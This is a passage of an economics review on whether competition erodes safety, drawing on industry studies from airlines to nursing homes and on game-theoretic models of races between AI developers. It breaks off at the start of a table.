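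*Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk 1987) found that a fatal crash cost the manufacturer's shareholders $21.3 million on average if it raised doubts about the plane's structure. Lawsuits and regulation could not explain all of this loss, so the market itself seems to punish unsafe manufacturers. But for a crash that killed 100 people, the loss would be $213,000 per death, which is a low price for a life. The figure may leave out some compensation that insurers paid.

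Airlines are a more disputed case. Other researchers cite several studies, including *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989), as evidence that accidents can significantly affect an airline's share price. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein also found large price movements, but they attributed these to short-term trading and denied that they give airlines a direct reason to be safer. A fall in the share price is therefore weak evidence of deterrence unless it lasts or reflects profits that the airline will lose.

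These studies are good evidence that markets don't ignore safety. They don't show that the market penalty for a failure is as large as the harm it causes, and they come from industries where failures are unusually easy to see.

### AI harms that slip through

Many harms from AI are harder to see. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. Many potential harms also fall on third parties. If somebody uses an AI system to make a fake sexual image of a real person, the victim suffers, but the user may be happy with the product. In such cases, competing for customers could make a developer less careful.

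Even customers who want a safe model have trouble recognising one. Developers know which problems came up in training and internal tests but often don't publish them, and public test scores are a poor substitute. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. They still scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models, so a buyer comparing the scores would have seen no reason to pay more for the safer version.

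Liability may not be enough to make safety profitable. Victims can sue AI companies under existing law, but a harmful output may depend on choices made by the developer, the company that built the application, the one that deployed it and the user. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain whether existing law is adequate for such cases. When a chatbot gives a traveller wrong advice, there is a record and an obvious defendant. But if thousands of people each lose a little money to frauds that used AI-written messages, most will never learn which model wrote the messages.

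A firm might be easily identified as the cause of a catastrophe but unable to pay for the damage. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, notes that a developer could make trillions from a sufficiently powerful system but would not be held liable if it caused human extinction. The expert calls this "privatized profits but socialized harms". This is one person's comment, but it follows from Shavell's argument. The expert adds that reckless development elsewhere threatens every AI company's own employees. A rival's accident can hurt them however careful their own company is.

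### Would an accident lose the race?

The reader who replied to Hermle suggested that a race might make developers more careful, because an early accident could make them lose the race. This is the reputation argument with the expected prize in place of *m*/*r*, so a developer has more to lose from an accident when the prize is larger.

But a bigger prize also makes finishing first more valuable. Suppose rushing makes a developer more likely to finish first but may cause an accident that puts it out of the race. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might raise this to 85 per cent by rushing, provided it avoids an accident. Rushing then improves its overall chance only if the risk of an accident is below about 6 per cent, because 94 per cent of 85 per cent is about 80 per cent. A straggler that can go from 10 per cent to 15 per cent will accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. The size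 of the prize does not change either limit, since doubling it doubles both the gain from rushing and the loss from an accident.

So the reader's suggestion is plausible for a developer with a comfortable lead, but much less so for one that is behind. Two developers who are level may also be reckless if a little extra speed greatly improves their chances of winning. A developer that can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent by rushing will accept an accident risk of up to 29 per cent. This calculation leaves out how each developer responds to its rivals, which formal models of races include.

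Winning may also be worth less than developers think. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly in a developer's own interest. If a powerful but unsafe system would harm the people who built it, some of the harm is not an externality, and they have a reason to slow down whatever their rivals do. That reason is weaker for a developer who expects a rival to build the same system a few months later anyway.

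An accident also makes a developer lose the race only if it happens early and is recognisably that developer's fault. If an accident led a government to halt every developer's work, a developer that was far behind might lose little, because it was unlikely to win anyway. A developer that expects a flaw to stay hidden until after it has won gains nothing in the race by taking the time to fix it.

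## Has stronger competition made other industries less safe?

Economists have tried to answer this question by counting accidents, injuries and deaths in industries where competition grew or money ran short. But most industries get safer as technology improves, so accidents can fall even where competition has harmed safety. If a bus company's crashes fall by 20 per cent after a rival arrives, they might have fallen by 30 per cent without one. Researchers therefore need a comparison, such as the earlier trend, similar firms that faced no new rivals, or the same firm in richer and poorer years.

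### Airlines after 1978

Until 1978 an American government agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then opened the industry to competition. Critics feared that airlines would pay for lower fares by skimping on maintenance and training, which passengers can't see.

Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991) found little sign that airline deregulation made flying less safe. Accidents per million flights fell by 54 per cent between the ten years before deregulation and the ten years after. But flying had been getting safer for decades, so the better test is whether the improvement slowed. Accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the trend of 1955 to 1977, although those for 1987 to 1990 were slightly above it.

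The causes of the accidents don't suggest that airlines skimped on safety either. In one study Rose reviews, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71 per cent, more than accidents overall. In another study, of 42 jet engines, airlines waited longer between overhauls after deregulation, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Airlines may simply have stopped doing maintenance that achieved nothing.

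The record of new airlines is less reassuring. Between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of dying was about 1 in 870,000 per flight on 19 new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on established ones. But the figure for new airlines is based on only three crashes, each at a different airline. When researchers counted all accidents, not only fatal ones, the new airlines did no worse than the established ones.

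Cheaper fares also led some people to fly instead of driving, and driving is more dangerous. Rose considered one estimate, of about 1,700 fewer road deaths a year, implausibly large. Even a fifth of that would be more than the number of passenger deaths on all U.S. airlines in any of the previous ten years.

The main weakness of this evidence is that deregulation applied to all the large airlines at once, so nobody knows how safe they would have become under the old rules. Safety improved so much that the gains could have masked a modest amount of harm from deregulation, and Rose's other study suggests how such harm might arise.

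Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so it is not merely that well-managed airlines are both safer and more profitable. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear link. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, may watch them more closely.

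By this estimate, if competition had cut every airline's margin by 5 points, accidents would have risen by about 5 per cent. That increase would have been hard to notice while the total was falling by half. So deregulation could have made flying slightly more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, even though flying became much safer overall.

Later research complicates the link with profit. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines were safest when their profits were much better or much worse than in the recent past, possibly because managers who are just short of a target are tempted to save a little on safety, while those who have missed it by a lot have nothing to gain from doing so.

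### Nuclear plants for sale

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, had a better comparison. Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. The other half stayed with utilities that charged state-regulated prices and could usually pass much of their costs on to customers.

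Hausman used difference-in-differences, a method that takes the change at the reactors that were sold and subtracts the change at the others. If unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.7 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.9 at the rest, the estimated effect of the sales would be a fall of 0.2 a year. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales, and Hausman found that their safety records before the sales were similar.

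*Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (Hausman, 2013), which includes an earlier version of the study, estimates that the sales reduced unplanned shutdowns and power changes by 17 per cent, fires by 46 per cent and serious sanctions from the safety regulator by 35 per cent. These estimates are imprecise, and the true effects could be zero, but the data make an increase of more than about 6 per cent in shutdowns or sanctions unlikely. The sold reactors also ran for more of the year, so there was more time for something to go wrong. Per unit of electricity generated, unplanned shutdowns and power changes fell by 28 per cent.

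An owner that sells power in a competitive market has good reason to prevent shutdowns, and much of the maintenance that prevents them also keeps the plant safe. Nuclear plants cost a lot to build but little to run, about 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour against 4.05 cents for plants that burn fossil fuels. If the fossil-fuel plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 each day it is idle.

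By the same reasoning, Hausman could have missed neglect of spent fuel storage or of the guards at the gate, because an owner loses no sales from it unless the regulator notices and closes the plant. Hausman also couldn't observe the risk of a meltdown, and federal law limits what the owner would have to pay after one.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis of unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and method. The improvement became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. That makes it doubtful that competition made reactors safer, but neither study found that it made them more dangerous.

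### Inspectors who want repeat business

Competition did do harm at vehicle testing stations. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Private garages carry out most of these tests. The state fixes the fee, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a garage can't attract drivers by charging less, but it can by letting dirty cars pass. A driver whose car failed was 11 per cent less likely to come back the following year, and a regular customer's repairs can be worth far more than the fee.

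A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, or by plugging the testing equipment into a clean car of the same model. Bennett and colleagues couldn't see anyone do this, so they looked at whether stations with more rivals passed more cars than expected given the cars' age, mileage and model.

Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars fail, so with each extra rival, about one in every hundred cars that should have failed passed. The effect was larger for cars whose results were easier to fake. New stations were the most lenient, as one would expect if they had few regular customers and needed to win some quickly.

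Stations with others nearby might appear more lenient because stations cluster where cars are better maintained, or because they learn tricks from their neighbours. To test these explanations, Bennett and colleagues used 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. These stations had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The study is strong evidence that competition caused the leniency, but it doesn't show how stations would behave if they were free to compete on price.

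New York tried to stop stations from cheating. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. But it had more than 10,000 stations, so one that cheated was unlikely to lose its licence in a given year.

Unlike the bus company's passengers, drivers in New York could see exactly what they were getting and were happy with the service, but the people who breathed the fumes had no say in which station the drivers chose.

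### Imports, debt and injured workers

Cuts to safety can harm workers even if customers are happy with the product. McManus and Schaur (2016), in *The effects of import competition on worker health*, studied American manufacturers during the surge in Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007. Injury rates rose in the industries that competed with the imports. Based on theory and earlier evidence, they had expected the biggest effect at small firms, which foreign competition hurts most.

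Imports change an industry in many ways at once, which makes the result harder to interpret. Factories may close, experienced workers may leave, and those who stay may have to work faster. Dangerous jobs may also move abroad, so that fewer people get hurt even if the remaining factories become less safe.

According to a Temple University (2025) summary of a later study, greater competition from Chinese imports reduced firms' investment in safety, and workers followed safety rules less. The effect was smaller at firms with distinctive products, in concentrated industries and where unions were strong. Firms with market power could apparently withstand more competition before they cut safety, and a union could make such cuts harder.

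A firm can run out of money without any change in competition. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise when companies have more debt or suddenly lose cash, and fall when they unexpectedly gain it. An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), compared the same workplaces over time and found that cash mattered most at companies already deep in debt. Wardlaw told The Safety Mag that such companies pay their lenders at the expense of "softer claims", whose value is harder to measure or takes longer to appear.

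Lenders can also apply the pressure directly. When a company breaks a condition of its loan, the lender gains more say in how the company is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety then declines and attributes this to the cost cuts that lenders demand.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that a company's value falls substantially as its injury rate rises. If the injuries cause that fall, a company with plenty of cash would make more money by preventing them. A company short of cash may know this and still be unable to pay for training this year that would save it money in three years. Competition can therefore reduce safety by leaving firms short of cash, even when safety is the profitable choice.

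### Nursing homes under new owners

Owners who want high returns can put pressure on a firm even when it has no new rivals and no trouble with its lenders. Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studied what happened to patients when these firms bought American nursing homes.

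Gupta and colleagues compared similar patients who lived nearer to or further from a nursing home owned by private equity, because people tend to choose a home near where they live. Comparing death rates alone would have been misleading, since the homes admitted healthier patients after private equity firms bought them. For patients whose choice depended on distance, going to a home owned by private equity raised the risk of death by about 11 per cent. Nurse staffing and compliance with standards of care also fell.

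The estimate applies only to those patients, and to short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. It is also valid only if patients who live near these homes have no other reason to be at greater risk. But the result fits how the industry works. The government sets much of what a home receives for each patient, so an owner who wants more profit has to cut costs, and nurses are one of the largest. A frail patient just out of hospital would also struggle to judge the staffing or move elsewhere.

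Private equity doesn't have this effect everywhere. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) found a large and lasting fall in worker injuries after private equity firms bought publicly traded American companies. They attribute the fall to managers no longer having to please the stock market every quarter. Whether determined owners improve safety or cut it may depend on whether it is profitable.

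### Racing to publish first

Scientists compete for credit, which goes mostly to whoever publishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025) examined how this competition affects the quality of work in structural biology, where researchers determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A public archive, the Protein Data Bank, holds the results along with objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

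A scientist who keeps working on a protein structure can improve it, but risks another team finishing first. More teams want to work on important proteins, so this risk is greatest where good work would be most valuable. Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and researchers solved their structures faster but less well.

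Important proteins might just be harder to study, so Hill and Stein looked at research groups whose funding depended less on publishing first. In these groups, the link between a protein's importance and poor-quality work was much weaker, so the race to publish probably causes most of the link.

This study is about quality more than safety, since a poor protein structure rarely hurts anyone directly. It is still useful because it separates the effect of haste from that of a shortage of money. The scientists who worked on the most promising proteins were not about to go bankrupt. They cut corners because a rival might finish a month earlier, and a bigger research budget would not have changed that.

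### English hospitals

In England, two rounds of reform increased competition between the same hospitals and had opposite results. From 1991 the government encouraged hospitals in the National Health Service to compete for contracts from local health authorities and some family doctors, who could negotiate prices. These buyers could see how long patients waited for treatment, but had little information about how many died.

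In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage compared hospitals that had many nearby rivals with hospitals that had few, both while the government was promoting competition and after it stopped. Where competition was stronger, more heart attack patients died, although waiting times got shorter. Hospitals seem to have shifted effort from quality of care, which buyers couldn't see, to waiting times, which they could.

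In 2006 the government let patients in England choose their hospital for planned treatment. By then it paid hospitals a fixed price for each type of case and published more information about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper, 2013) found that death rates then fell more where hospitals faced more competition, and that those hospitals did not spend more to achieve this.

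To see why prices and information might matter so much, suppose a hospital receives a price *p* for an operation that costs it *k*. An improvement in care costs *f* a year and attracts *n* more patients. The hospital gains from the improvement if

(*p* − *k*) × *n* > *f*.

Suppose a hospital is paid £5,000 per patient, treating each one costs £4,000, and £200,000 of extra nursing would attract 250 more patients if they all knew about it. Those patients would bring in £250,000 after treatment costs, so the hospital hires the nurses. If only half of them hear about the extra nursing, they would bring in £125,000, and the hospital doesn't hire the nurses. The same happens if they all hear about it but competition has pushed the price down to £4,500.

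More competition makes it easier for patients to switch hospitals, which raises *n* for anything they can see. When prices aren't fixed, it also lowers *p*. If the price is fixed above cost, only the first effect remains, so hospitals compete by improving whatever patients and their doctors notice.

But the two reforms differed in more than their prices. The health service had much more money in the 2000s, and heart attack treatment had improved. Allyson Pollock and colleagues pointed out in *The Lancet* in 2011 that people having heart attacks don't choose their hospital, so patient choice shouldn't have affected whether they lived. Defenders of these studies reply that heart attack deaths are a sign of how well a whole hospital is run. That is possible, but it means the studies measured the effect of competition for patients who choose their hospital by looking at deaths among patients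 who don't.

### Boeing and Volkswagen

Large companies can cut corners for years and survive being caught. In late 2010 the aircraft maker Airbus announced a version of its A320 that used much less fuel. Boeing had been considering a completely new plane, but it risked losing customers who didn't want to wait for one. In 2011 it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737 instead.

The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down without the pilot's input. The software relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under pressure to save money and keep to its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane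 if pilots needed simulator training, so it had good reason not to draw attention to the software.

Volkswagen deceived the regulator by selling diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and switched on the pollution controls only then. According to AEI, an American think tank, the cars with 2.0-litre engines from model years 2009 to 2015 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The fraud came to light in 2015 and cost the company more than €30 billion. In 2016 Volkswagen sold more vehicles than any other carmaker in the world.

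Boeing paid around $20 billion in direct costs, and Airbus delivered more planes than Boeing every year from 2019 to 2025. But an airline that stopped buying from Boeing had only one other large supplier, Airbus, which had a waiting list of several years.

Passengers do little to punish a manufacturer after a crash. In 1979 a DC-10 built by McDonnell Douglas crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. According to Rose's review, the DC-10's share of passengers on the 18 routes studied was no lower six months later. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, about one in three passengers avoided the plane for two weeks, but bookings were almost back to normal within two months. The manufacturer's shares fell sharply in 1979, but they also fell when the FAA grounded the whole DC-10 fleet, so investors may have worried more about the regulator than about losing passengers.

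These cases refute the idea that a market quickly removes firms that neglect safety. They don't show that neglect pays, since both companies would almost certainly have been richer without it. They also can't show that competition caused the neglect. We know about Boeing and Volkswagen because they are enormous, and a small firm that did the same and went bankrupt would have attracted little attention. Finding out whether competition encourages cheating requires comparing many companies, including those that didn't cheat.

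Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared competition with cheating by carmakers, using emissions measured outside the laboratory. The study measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose from. Stronger competition was associated with more cheating. As at the testing stations, other people breathed the exhaust from cars that the buyers liked.

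### When does competition lower safety?

The industry studies suggest that how competition affects safety might depend on whether buyers can see how safe a firm is, whether a regulator sets a minimum safety standard, whether firms can set their own prices, and where the pressure comes from.

| Setting | What buyers could see | Prices | Source of pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Very little | Free from 1978 | Rivals | No visible harm, but more accidents after less profitable years |
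| US nuclear reactors | Nothing | Free after the sale | Rivals | No harm found |
| New York testing stations | Whether the car passed | Fixed | Rivals | More dirty cars passed |
| US manufacturers | Little about injuries | Free | Imports, debt | More injuries |
| US nursing homes | Some of the care | Mostly fixed | Owners | More deaths |
| Structural biology | Much of the quality, after publication | None | Rivals | Poorer work |
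| English hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times | Negotiated | Rivals | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | More about quality | Fixed | Rivals | Fewer deaths |

Whether customers can see how safe a service is helps explain the difference between the two English reforms, but other factors must matter too. Electricity customers can't tell how well a reactor is run, yet reactors did not become less safe. And the testing stations became worse precisely because their customers could see what they were getting. In both cases, firms did what made them money. A reactor's owner loses money as soon as the reactor shuts down, whereas a testing station loses money when it is honest. So whether a lapse soon costs the firm money matters more than whether its customers know about it.

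Airlines are harder to explain this way. Savage writes that safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, but that airlines rarely compete on it openly and market failures leave the mainstream ones about equally safe. If airlines had followed the hospital pattern, letting them set their own fares when passengers couldn't see how safe they were should have made flying more dangerous. Regulation is the most likely reason that it didn't. In 1978 the FAA also tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes, and required better training, maintenance and equipment. Their passenger death rate fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85, while competition was increasing.

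A rule sets a minimum only if somebody can check that firms follow it. New York's testing stations broke a clear rule that was hard to enforce, and Volkswagen wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Boeing's own employees did much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf. The nuclear regulator, by contrast, keeps inspectors at the plants and can shut a reactor down.

Fixed prices may help or harm safety, depending on how firms respond to them. Firms that can't compete on price compete harder on everything else. In England after 2006 this may have led to better care, but in New York it led to leniency. Fixed prices can also leave cutting costs as the only way for owners to raise profits, as in the nursing homes.

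Different sources of pressure call for different remedies. If a manufacturer neglects safety because it has run out of cash, a loan or some market power can help. Neither would stop a testing station from passing cars that pollute too much to keep its customers, or a scientist from rushing to beat a rival. Pressure from owners can make a firm more safe or less safe.

This pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Four conditions with two possible answers each can combine in sixteen ways, and the table has only eight settings. With so few cases, someone who already knows the results can find conditions to fit almost any of them. A fairer test would be to predict the outcome for an industry nobody has studied yet, then check the prediction.

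The studies support the weak claim that competition can push firms towards less safety, though not in every industry. They do not support the strong claim that it forces every firm to become less safe, since many stations with several rivals nearby still failed dirty cars. The effects range from one wrongly passed car in a hundred for each extra rival to an 11 per cent higher risk of death, so knowing that competition is generally bad for safety would not help us much to predict the size of the harm.

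All of these studies measure failures that happen often enough to count. The 103 reactors in Hausman's data averaged slightly less than one unplanned shutdown or power change a year, and none had a meltdown. A company could get better at avoiding everyday breakdowns while its risk of a catastrophe rose, and none of these methods would detect the added risk until the catastrophe happened.

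## What do economic models predict for a race between AI developers?

Economists who study the risk of catastrophe in AI development have to rely on models. The models in this section describe a race, which lowers safety in a different way than market selection does.

Selection can work even if the managers of the two bus companies never think about each other, but firms in a race look ahead and compete for a prize. For AI developers, the prize may be a first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in customers, data or capability that goes to whoever releases first. Suppose two developers each have enough money for ten years and plan six months of testing. If one expects the other to test for only five months, it may cut its own testing to four. If that expectation is correct, both models will be less safe, even though neither company has grown, shrunk or run short of money.

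Safety can therefore fall in a race even if market selection is weak. It can also fall much faster than it would through selection, because managers can change their plans as soon as they expect a rival to change theirs. Slack protects safety less in a race than it does against selection, since a rich firm may want the prize as much as a poor one. But the firms in a race may all prefer to go more slowly, so an agreement or a common rule could make them all better off.

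### The original model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gave the argument its first well-known mathematical form. In its model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

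A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of finishing first by *x*/*μ*. Taking first place from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But with *n* teams, it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *x*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

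*s* × *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*e* × *n*).

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, and with enmity (*e*) and *μ* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. Halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 per cent for five. Doubling *μ*, which makes talent matter more relative to corner-cutting, has the same effect. Competing teams therefore sometimes take every precaution even in this model, which people often cite as proof that races are dangerous.

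### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

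Firms race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that this happens because a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose the first AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm $200 billion, and otherwise earns its maker $100 billion. The firm that builds it has an expected gain of $60 billion and an expected loss of $80 billion, so it ends up $20 billion worse off on average. If a rival builds it first, the firm loses $80 billion on average. Every firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each firm is on average $60 billion better off building it first.

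Making the catastrophe worse does not change this. If it cost each firm $2,000 billion, the winner would expect to lose $740 billion and the others $800 billion, and the difference would still be $60 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about when to release a system. Because every competitor faces the same catastrophe, its size does not affect the decision.

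This reasoning holds only if the danger is the same whoever wins. A developer that believes its own AGI would be safer than a rival's has a stronger reason to race, and that reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. If both developers believe this, at least one is wrong, but both will race harder.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on danger reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting computing power in such a market could therefore make AGI more dangerous.

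A firm in this model can also benefit from committing to go slowly. If its rivals believe the commitment, they have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. The researchers told UChicago Harris that a developer asking for regulation may likewise be acting in its own interest, because common rules reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals.

### Releasing too early, or not at all

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the release of a finished model rather than its development. Two firms have similar models that may be unsafe. Each can release its model in the first period, or test it first and decide in the second period whether to release it. A release reveals whether the model is safe, and if it isn't, the firm pays damages and withdraws it. If only one firm releases in the first period and its model is safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market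 when its rival enters later.

Suppose the whole market is worth $100 million per period to a firm with a safe model, while an unsafe model would cost the firm $100 million in damages. Each model has a 52 per cent chance of being unsafe, so releasing one untested loses $4 million on average. If testing finds every flaw, the firms' combined profit would be highest if they waited for the test results.

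But suppose a firm that releases first would keep 70 per cent of the market instead of 50. The larger share is worth an extra $20 million in the second period if both models turn out to be safe. If the firms' risks have a correlation of 0.5, both models are safe about 36 per cent of the time, so the head start is worth about $7 million on average. Since $7 million is more than $4 million, each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. Because both release early, neither gets a head start, and each is $2 million worse off on average than if both had waited. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower safety because the others do, until all are less safe than they would jointly choose.

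If the first firm to release would keep only 60 per cent of the market, its head start is worth about $3.6 million, which is not enough to make it release alone. But if it expects its rival to release, releasing too costs it only $2 million, because the two firms share the market and the losses. Both may then wait, or both may release early because each expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this early release a race driven by fear of missing out. If the first firm would keep only 55 per cent, both wait.

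Similar technology makes the race more likely. If two models always have the same flaws, both are safe 48 per cent of the time in this example, so a firm with a safe model more often faces a rival whose model is also safe. This makes a head start more valuable, and keeping 60 per cent of the market is enough to make both firms release early.

Shared flaws can also have the opposite effect. If tests miss a lot, the cheapest way for a firm to learn whether its model is safe is to let a similar rival release first. Both firms may then wait for each other, even though their combined profit would be higher if at least one released early. Choi and colleagues find that as the danger rises, firms first race to the bottom, then release early too rarely, and finally don't release early at all, whether or not they face competition.

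"Too little" refers to the firms' joint profit. Society may still want them to wait, because the firms don't bear the full harm. Choi and colleagues show how liability can correct this for a firm without rivals. If a disaster costs society *D*, and a safe model brings customers a benefit *C* for every pound of the firm's profit, the firm should pay *D*/(1 + *C*). When customers gain as much as the firm does, it should pay half the harm because it receives half the benefit. With two firms, this liability would not be enough, because each would still want a head start.

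The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does any more damage. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for a system that nobody can switch off.

### Restraint without an agreement

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily hold back. Each firm sees the other's progress and at every moment chooses a speed between zero and full. Safety research advances at a steady pace, slower than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike and permanently end both firms' profits. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of disaster per year is constant while this gap lasts.

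Each firm can race, by always going at full speed, or pace itself to stay level with safety research. Suppose a year at full speed raises a firm's profit by about 12 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 8 per cent, and safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves, each gains 6 percentage points of profit growth a year from its own extra progress and loses 4 from its rival's, a net gain of 2 points. But if the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader loses the full 6 points.

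These two numbers mark the boundaries between three cases:

| Chance of disaster per year while ahead of safety research | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | They race |
| Between 2% and 6% | They race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 6% | They pace |

Below 2 per cent, the extra growth outweighs the danger, so both firms prefer racing. Between 2 and 6 per cent, both would be better off pacing, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to keep racing. Above 6 per cent, a leader would rather slow down for a while than keep racing, even if its rival never slows down. In symbols, the boundaries are (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, *α* is what a firm gains from its own progress, and *β* is what it loses from its rival's.

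Faster safety research encourages restraint because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If safety research advanced at three quarters of full speed, the boundaries would fall to 1 and 3 per cent. Patience also encourages restraint if the danger rises as the firms get further ahead of safety research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, so greater danger could weaken restraint and raise the danger further.

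The firms may still show much less restraint than other people would want. In the example, both firms race even when the chance of disaster is 1.9 per cent a year, or about one in three over twenty years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. If they also cared about the harm to others, restraint would be easier to sustain.

Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If their capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, waiting for it to catch up would mean years of danger and lost growth, so the leader keeps racing even where pacing would otherwise work. The model assumes that both firms know how great the danger is, but one developer might put it at 1 per cent and another at 10 per cent.

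### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a race speeds up development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it outperforms human scientists in every field. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each has a valuable company and one also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, to 55 per cent if it arrives a year before two rivals that are level with each other.

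Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. If a common rule sets the same research share for all three developers, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard (roughly the chance of catastrophe added up over the period), which compensates them for receiving their money a month later. A developer that chooses its own share requires about 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 compensate for the delay in payment, 0.5 are needed because the developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 compensate for its worse odds of winning the prize.

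| | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
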